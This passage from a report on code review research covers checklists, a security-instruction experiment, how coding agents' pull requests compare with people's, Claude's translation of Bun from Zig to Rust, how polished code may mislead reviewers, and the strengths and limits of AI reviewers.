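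The checklist reduced reported load in change B, where people who used it averaged 4.7 points, compared with 5.3 for people without guidance (p < 0.01). The researchers see this as initial evidence that a checklist improves reviews by lowering load. But in that change, participants' load had no clear relation to how many defects they found. The checklist may have made the review feel easier and, separately, pointed a few people towards a defect.

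### An instruction to look for security problems

A much simpler aid had a far larger effect in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. They asked 150 participants, 71 percent of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code had two vulnerabilities, defects that an attacker could exploit. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

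The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received no special instruction. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same instruction and a checklist, with either 22 questions or only the seven relevant to the code. Each checklist covered both vulnerabilities, and the researchers asked participants to work through every question.

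| Group | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22 questions | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7 questions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper gives the last figure as 61 percent, but 28 of 41 is 68 percent.)

The paper says that participants with an instruction were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is again an odds ratio presented as a ratio of probabilities. Across both vulnerabilities, participants found 12 percent without an instruction and 54 percent with the instruction alone, so they were about four and a half times as likely to find one. That is still a larger improvement than reordering files or splitting changes has produced in any experiment.

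The tailored checklist added little or nothing to the instruction, but the experiment can't exclude a useful benefit. For MD5, a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 percentage points worse with the tailored checklist to 28 points better. For the logged password, it runs from 22 points worse to 22 better.

The instruction may work less well in daily use. People who hear that an experiment is about security can guess that the code has a security problem, so they have good reason to keep looking. If a team puts the same instruction on every change, its reviewers get no such hint and may soon stop noticing the instruction. An instruction that appears only on changes involving passwords or payments would be more informative.

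It's also unknown whether telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities makes them miss more ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed other problems from the code. In a real review, time spent checking a log message might otherwise have gone to finding a wrong comparison operator.

### Attention and knowledge

Among participants who missed the logged password without the instruction, nine said they had been concentrating on something other than security, and four said they lacked the necessary knowledge. Reviewers know that passwords are secret, so most who look at that line with security in mind have a fair chance of seeing the problem. The instruction, like a colleague's comment about one null check, reminded people to look for something they could already recognize.

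MD5 is different because a reviewer has to know that it is unsafe. Lack of knowledge was the most common reason for missing it, both with and without the instruction. One participant with a checklist considered the choice of MD5 and decided it was good.

People gave these explanations from memory after learning the answers, and someone who overlooked a line may prefer to say that they were concentrating on something else. But the experiment itself is evidence that attention matters. Random assignment should have made knowledge similar across the groups, and a sentence and a definition can't have taught anyone about MD5. If the groups were as similar as intended and chance played no part, at least 40 percentage points of the difference in finding it must have come from people using knowledge they already had.

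A checklist can sometimes make up for missing knowledge. One participant searched online for the strength of MD5 after reading a question about it, and the question reminded another that MD5 is unsafe. A question that named MD5 as unsafe would have helped more people. But if a team can state a rule that precisely, a program can often check it, so the questions left for people will tend to need judgment.

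In the library loan desk example, a reviewer needs both attention and knowledge. The checklist question "Are these amounts in the same unit?" would draw a reviewer's attention to the number 1000, but someone who doesn't know about the ten-dollar rule might still think it's a sensible limit. The team could add the rule to the description of the change, where it would help every reviewer, with or without a checklist.

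### How recommended reviewers guide themselves

Skilled reviewers often have their own methods. *Code Review Comprehension* observed ten reviewers thinking aloud during their normal work. Most were recruited through recommendations from colleagues or other experts. The 25 changes they reviewed ranged from 2 lines to more than 34,000, though most of the lines in the largest change were in an automatically generated file.

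In 23 reviews, people began by gathering context from the title and description, and sometimes from related discussions or other changes. They generally read small changes (up to about 176 lines in six files) straight through. For larger changes, they chose an approach based on what they found. Some reviewed the easy files first so they could concentrate on the rest. Others started with the core of the change and followed the data from there, or divided the work by commit or function.

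Dividing the work can hide the connections between the parts, so in two reviews people ended by reading the whole change straight through, a step the guided checklist did not include.

The reviewers also compared the code with what they expected, and sometimes with the solution they would have preferred. Several liked to agree on a solution with the author in advance. One said that after such an agreement, "I don't need to challenge so much". This saves time, but it could encourage confirmation bias. If the author and reviewer both forget that the loan desk's limit is in cents, the code will match what they both expect, and the reviewer may miss the error.

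The study can't show which of these habits catch defects, because nobody seeded errors or counted what the reviewers missed. Reviewers may also have earned their reputation for good reviews partly through tact or quick replies. The habits may depend on experience too. A reviewer can start with the core of a change only if they can recognize it, and many of the developers in the guided-checklist experiment had trouble understanding the code. An explanation of the program might have helped novices more than either checklist.

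### When a checklist narrows the search

Teams often build checklists from defects they have already found. Laitenberger and colleagues warn that this can lead reviewers to overlook kinds of defect that nobody has recorded. A team that has never had a problem with units won't have a question about them on its checklist, and a reviewer who has answered every question may feel that the review is complete.

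There is little evidence on how often a checklist narrows a reviewer's search, because the main experiments couldn't detect it. Every defect in the guided-checklist experiment had a related question, and so did both vulnerabilities in the security experiment. To measure this effect, researchers would need to seed some defects that the checklist covers and others that it doesn't. If the checklist narrows the search, reviewers who use it should find more of the defects it covers, but fewer of the others, than reviewers who don't.

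Laitenberger and colleagues note that checklists often have too many questions and too little explanation of how to answer them. Checklists also don't require readers to record how they reached an answer. In the security experiment, some people ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. A tick may therefore mean that someone tested the limit with three different borrowers, or only that they wanted to finish.

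*AIRA* (2026), a checklist for inspecting AI-generated code, addresses part of this problem by letting inspectors answer "pass", "fail" or "unknown". They choose "unknown" when they can't decide without running the program or learning more about it, and they treat an unknown on the most critical questions as a failure until someone has checked. This is sensible because a reviewer who doesn't know the library's limit can say so. However, the checklist's broadest test, which compared 1,910 files from AI-attributed and human-written projects, measured differences in the code, so it can't show whether people find more defects when they use the list.

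Reviewers are also developing such routines themselves. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 62.5 percent of respondents described deeper checks of AI-generated code, including its tests, edge cases and security. A few already have an AI model look for common problems before a person reviews the change. An AI could also write a checklist for each change, which would avoid a long list of irrelevant questions, but reviewers would have to judge whether the questions were the right ones. At Meta, reviewers who saw AI-generated fixes felt responsible for checking those too, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025).

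A tailored list could narrow a reviewer's search more than a general one. If an AI doesn't notice that the fee calculator now returns dollars, it probably won't write a question about units, and its seven questions about the loan desk, though well chosen, will all be about something else. Reviewers could guard against this by reading the change and writing down any concerns before opening the list, then using the questions to look for what they missed. This takes extra time, and none of these experiments tested it.

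## Large changes written by coding agents

In most comparisons, coding agents' changes to open-source projects in 2025 were about as large as people's, or smaller. If agents produced much larger changes than people do, every limit on a reviewer's attention would matter more.

### How agents' changes compare with people's

Most of the measurements come from AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests opened by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests, and the later version in *VeeReview* (2026) has 932,791. AIDev was also the shared dataset for a 2026 research challenge at MSR, a conference on mining software repositories, so many papers analyze the same changes.

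*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared all the merged changes in its version of the dataset. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) sampled equal numbers of agents' and people's changes from the same periods of the same Python projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected its own data and compared Claude Code's changes with changes the same developers made without it.

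| Study | Agents' changes | People's changes | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | 24,014 | 5,081 | Agents fewer | Agents fewer |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 | 2,275 | Almost no difference | No significant difference |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 567 | 567 | Median of 2 for both | Median of 48 added by agents, 24 by people |

The results differ partly because the agents differ. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that Codex made 65 percent of the changes from popular projects in AIDev and Claude Code made 1 percent, so a pooled result is weak evidence about Claude Code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked at each agent separately and found that Claude Code's changes tended to be larger than people's, while Copilot's tended to be smaller. Ignoring ties, a random Claude Code change would have more changed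 lines than a random human change about 64 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for a Copilot change. The Claude Code result comes from at most 166 merged changes, and people may have given that agent bigger tasks.

It is also hard to compare agent-written changes fairly with human-written ones. *VeeReview* found no suitable human-written change in the same repository for 2,194 of its 3,760 agent-written changes. Averages can mislead too. Ogenrwot and Businge report that human-written changes usually have more commits, yet their totals work out to 18 commits per agent-written change and fewer than 5 per human-written one, so a minority of agent-written changes must have had a very large number.

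Descriptions differ far more than code. Claude Code's had a median of 355 words, compared with 56 for the same developers working without it.

Studies disagree on whether agents mix tasks in one change more often than people do. Watanabe and colleagues found more than one purpose in 39.9 percent of Claude Code's changes and 12.2 percent of people's in a sample of accepted changes. The most common combinations were a feature, a fix or a restructuring together with tests, which usually belong in the same change. But only 40 of the 213 Claude Code changes involved tests, so at least 45 (21 percent) combined other purposes, though some of those may have paired code with its documentation. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) reports the opposite for patches that resolve a reported issue, where people mixed in restructuring more often than agents did. An agent that starts from one issue has a narrow goal,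 which may explain the difference.

The share of agents' pull requests that touched a test file also rose, from 31 to 52 percent during 2025, according to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026). *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found test changes in 49.6 percent of 4,387 Java and Python pull requests that altered the code being tested.

Agents' changes seem to get much the same reception as people's. In the matched Python sample, agents' changes received 2.24 comments on average and people's received 1.54, but the median was one for both. Bots may have written some of the extra comments, since Farrag cites a study in which bot reviewers appeared more often on agents' pull requests. Maintainers accepted 83.8 percent of the Claude Code changes and 91.0 percent of those the same developers made without it. The median time to merge didn't differ significantly,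 at 1.23 hours for Claude Code changes and 1.04 hours for people's. With medians that short, many changes in both groups can't have had a long review.

All these figures describe agents from 2025. Agents can now take on much longer tasks, and a few of the resulting changes are too large for anyone to review line by line.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Until 2026 it consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of code in the Zig programming language, not counting comments. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude did the translation in 11 days in May while Sumner supervised. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner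 estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

The resulting pull request added more than a million lines. Participants in the working memory experiment spent about three seconds per line on the longest change they reviewed. At that pace, one person would need over 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to read Sumner's pull request once. He relied on several other checks:

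- Before the translation began, he and Claude wrote a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and he tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.
- For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw none of the first one's reasoning and had instructions to find reasons why the code was wrong. Another instance then made the corrections.
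- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors at one stage, and Claude worked through them.
- Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million assertions, had to pass on every platform. Sumner checked that they were really running and says that nobody skipped or deleted any.

Sumner read a lot of the code himself, with the two languages side by side, and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions and let Claude redo the work instead of correcting the code by hand.

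The rewrite still introduced nineteen known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Bun's `assert` in Zig always runs the code inside its parentheses, but Rust's release builds leave out `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. One such check, which would have looked almost identical in both languages to a reviewer, contained the code that added a file to a list, so release builds never added the file.

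Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the project's success. Outsiders can check some of his account. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, which suggests that the rewrite was in wide use by July. Later that month, in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) objected that Bun still had no official release in Rust. That release came on August 20, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026).

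Few large changes are this easy to check. The old program already defined the right behavior, and the tests existed before Claude wrote any code. If an agent writes a new late-fee rule for the library, reviewers have no earlier version to compare it with, and the agent will probably write the tests too.

### Which limits get worse

The studies here mostly measure how often reviewers meet conditions that make review harder, so the effect on reviewers has to be inferred from experiments with human-written code. Showing directly that agents' changes make a limit worse would require an experiment that compares how many defects reviewers miss in agent-written and human-written changes.

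| Limit | What agents' changes are like | Evidence that reviewers miss more |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | Usually no more than people's; more with Claude Code | Inference from human-written changes |
| Defects spread over several places | Comments refer to outside code about as often as on people's changes | Inference from human-written changes |
| Mixed tasks | More common in one comparison, less common in another | Weak even for human-written changes |
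| Machine comments | Bot reviewers are more common | Inference from one small experiment with GPT-4 |
| Tests by the same author | About half of code changes include tests | Inference from tests that people wrote |
| Expectations about the author | Reviewers look longer at code with an AI label | Direct for attention, no data on missed defects |

When an agent changes many files, reviewers will probably give each file less attention, as they seem to with people's changes. Many small changes can also overload reviewers. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated contributor on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27, a net increase of about 67 a day. Splitting these pull requests would only make the queue longer. The experiments on file order studied fatigue within one change, so they can't show how well someone reviews a change after many others that day.

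Delocalized defects may become harder to find even if changes don't get longer, because reviewers may know less about the code. Familiar facts, such as the unit of the library's fee, take up little working memory, but if an agent wrote the fee calculator, perhaps nobody on the team is familiar with it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites Storey's argument that AI can leave a team with "cognitive debt", a loss of shared understanding of its own program. If Storey is right, the same defect would take reviewers more effort to find each year. This is still only an argument, and Farrag's comparison of comments can't test it.

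Coding agents may increase the influence of machine comments simply because a larger share of agents' pull requests have them. The GPT-4 experiment used ordinary programs, so it doesn't show whether people rely more on an AI reviewer when another AI wrote the code.

Tests are a bigger worry in principle, because an agent that misunderstands a rule can write the same mistake into both the code and its test. People do this too, and counting test files can't show whether agents do it more. Reviewers don't seem to approve changes just because they include tests. In the Java and Python data, maintainers merged 62 percent of the agents' code changes that came with tests and 77 percent of those without. The changes with tests were probably more ambitious, so this doesn't mean that adding tests makes a merge less likely.

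As for expectations, Khojah and colleagues found that an AI label made people look longer, but didn't measure whether they caught more.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found evidence that agents' changes don't slip more defects past reviewers overall. They traced later bug fixes back to the commits that had last changed the faulty lines. Agents' merged changes were less likely than people's to contain such a commit in all four stages of a project's use of agents, though the difference was tiny and significant only in the last stage. Developers also used agents mainly for repetitive, well-defined work, which is less likely to cause bugs. The study therefore gives some reassurance about the changes agents made in 2025, but not about a change like the Bun rewrite.

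### When polish stops being a clue

The way agents' code reads may also affect reviewers. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take something in, and people often mistake this ease for a quality of the thing itself. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, participants were more likely to judge a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the color of the text made it easy to read.

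Something similar could happen in code review. Clear names, consistent formatting and a well-organized description make a change easier to read, and a reviewer may conclude that the author was careful. One student in the first eye-tracking experiment passed over a piece of code because it looked typical, and assumed it was correct.

When a person writes the code, polish is some evidence of testing, because someone who takes the time to improve names and explanations has probably spent some on testing too. Suppose that half of a team's changes are well tested, and that developers polish 80 percent of these but only 20 percent of the rest. A polished change then has an 80 percent chance of being well tested. If an agent polishes every change, that chance falls to 50 percent, and a reviewer who still relies on polish will overestimate it. The right response is to ignore polish rather than treat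 it as a bad sign, because a tidy change is no worse than an untidy one.

Good style can also make a defect harder to see. Suppose an agent had switched the library's fee from cents to dollars and tidied up the loan desk in the same change:

```
src/main/Limits.java
+   /** The unpaid fee at which the library stops lending. */
+   static final int MAX_UNPAID_FEE = 1000;

src/main/LoanDesk.java
+   /** Lends only to account holders who owe less than the limit. */
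    boolean mayBorrow(Borrower b) {
-       return calculator.fee(b.daysLate) < 1000;
+       return b.hasAccount()
+           && calculator.fee(b.daysLate) < Limits.MAX_UNPAID_FEE;
    }
```

Many programmers would prefer this version because a name explains more than a bare number. But the number is now in a third file, and the loan desk's line reads like a statement of the library's policy. To find the defect, the reviewer has to open `Limits.java` and question the unit. A more informative name, `MAX_UNPAID_FEE_CENTS`, would have revealed the defect to anyone who knew that the calculator returns dollars. Polish can therefore hide or expose a defect, depending on what the names and comments say.

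Explanations can also both help and mislead reviewers. A 355-word description might mention the ten-dollar rule, which the reviewer needs to know, but explain the limit so smoothly that the reviewer never thinks to check it. Ogenrwot and Businge measured how closely descriptions resembled the code changes they accompanied, and agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's. But a description can match the code perfectly when both are wrong, and they note that their measure doesn't cover code quality or reviewers' understanding.

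During the Bun rewrite, Sumner came to treat long explanations as a warning sign. Claude had begun adding long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. The comments stopped within hours. A reviewer can easily apply the same rule, though one engineer's experience doesn't show that long comments generally accompany bad code.

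Reviewers don't accept everything that looks finished. Developers revised 45 percent of the Claude Code changes they accepted, and bug fixes made up 47.7 percent of the revisions. Style improvements made up 23.4 percent, so agents' code doesn't always meet a project's own style standards.

Fluency could help or hinder defect detection overall. Code that is easy to read puts less extraneous load on working memory, which should help reviewers find defects, but unearned trust should make them search less carefully. The experiments with AI labels can't separate the two effects, because they changed the supposed author but not the code. A better test would seed the same defect in a tidy and an untidy version of a change, add a confident explanation to half the copies of each version, and count how many reviewers find the defect. The explanation should be accurate but omit the defect, as a real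 one would if the author hadn't noticed it.

### Asking the agent for an easier change

Agents could also make reviewing easier. A person who has just finished a large change may resent being asked to split it into five, but an agent will do it in minutes. Watanabe and colleagues describe maintainers who closed a large Claude Code change in favor of "smaller, more focused PRs". A reviewer could also ask the agent to present related files in sequence, or to add a note beside each edit that depends on another file.

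Agents are getting better at the mechanical work of splitting changes. The splitting method that Jiang and colleagues tested on agent-written patches produced steps that all ran, and they cite a new benchmark, AtomicCommitBench, in which coding agents rebuild a commit history from a single combined patch. It is less clear that reviewers would benefit, since neither splitting people's changes nor keeping related parts together has reliably helped reviewers find more defects. Agents make these aids easier to produce but no more effective. The reduced effort is a good reason to use them where they save reviewers time or irritation.

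Like a human author's guide, notes from the agent that wrote the code would leave out whatever the agent had overlooked. A team could instead have a second agent write the notes from the diff alone, as Sumner did with his AI reviewers. That agent would not start from the first agent's reasoning, though it might well make the same mistake independently if it uses the same model.

### Reviewers that don't get tired

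AI reviewers can read the last of 1,448 files with the same instructions as the first. In the Bun rewrite, they also found defects that depended on code elsewhere. In one case, the new code called an outside library to close a connection, then immediately freed the connection's memory. The library closes connections a moment after the call, so it would have used memory that had already been freed. The code compiled and looked plausible, but an AI reviewer that was given only the diff caught the problem using knowledge of how the library behaves.

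An AI doesn't tire, but it may still review long code less well than short code. When Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo all the changed files in a pull request at once instead of one at a time, it made even fewer of the suggestions that people had made. That model is old, and current ones handle long inputs much better.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues studied how much work newer AI reviewers do. They ran a team of four reviewing agents and one repairing agent on 465 agent-written pull requests, using three different models. They counted the tokens used, which are the small units of text that models process, and scored the code from 1 to 10 for maintainability. Depending on the model, the team used 22 to 35 percent fewer tokens on code with a typical good score (9.7) than on code with a typical poor one (2.8). On poor code, the reviewing agents took more steps but didn't write more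 comments. The association between maintainability and token use disappeared when the researchers adjusted for file size, so the extra work may have come mostly from reading long files. The pull requests had no deliberately planted defects, so the study can't show whether the agents missed more in those files.

AI reviewers' mistakes may also follow a pattern, while a tired person's are more scattered. If a model doesn't notice that `debug_assert!` behaves differently from `assert`, it may miss the same problem in every file, and a second reviewer using the same model may miss it too. A person's time is therefore better spent finding out what the AI reviewers get wrong, as Sumner did, than reading a random sample of lines they have already checked.

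People may still end up with more to review. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of a company where AI tools roughly doubled the number of pull requests per engineer. Automated reviews came to outnumber human ones, but the load on each remaining human reviewer also roughly doubled.
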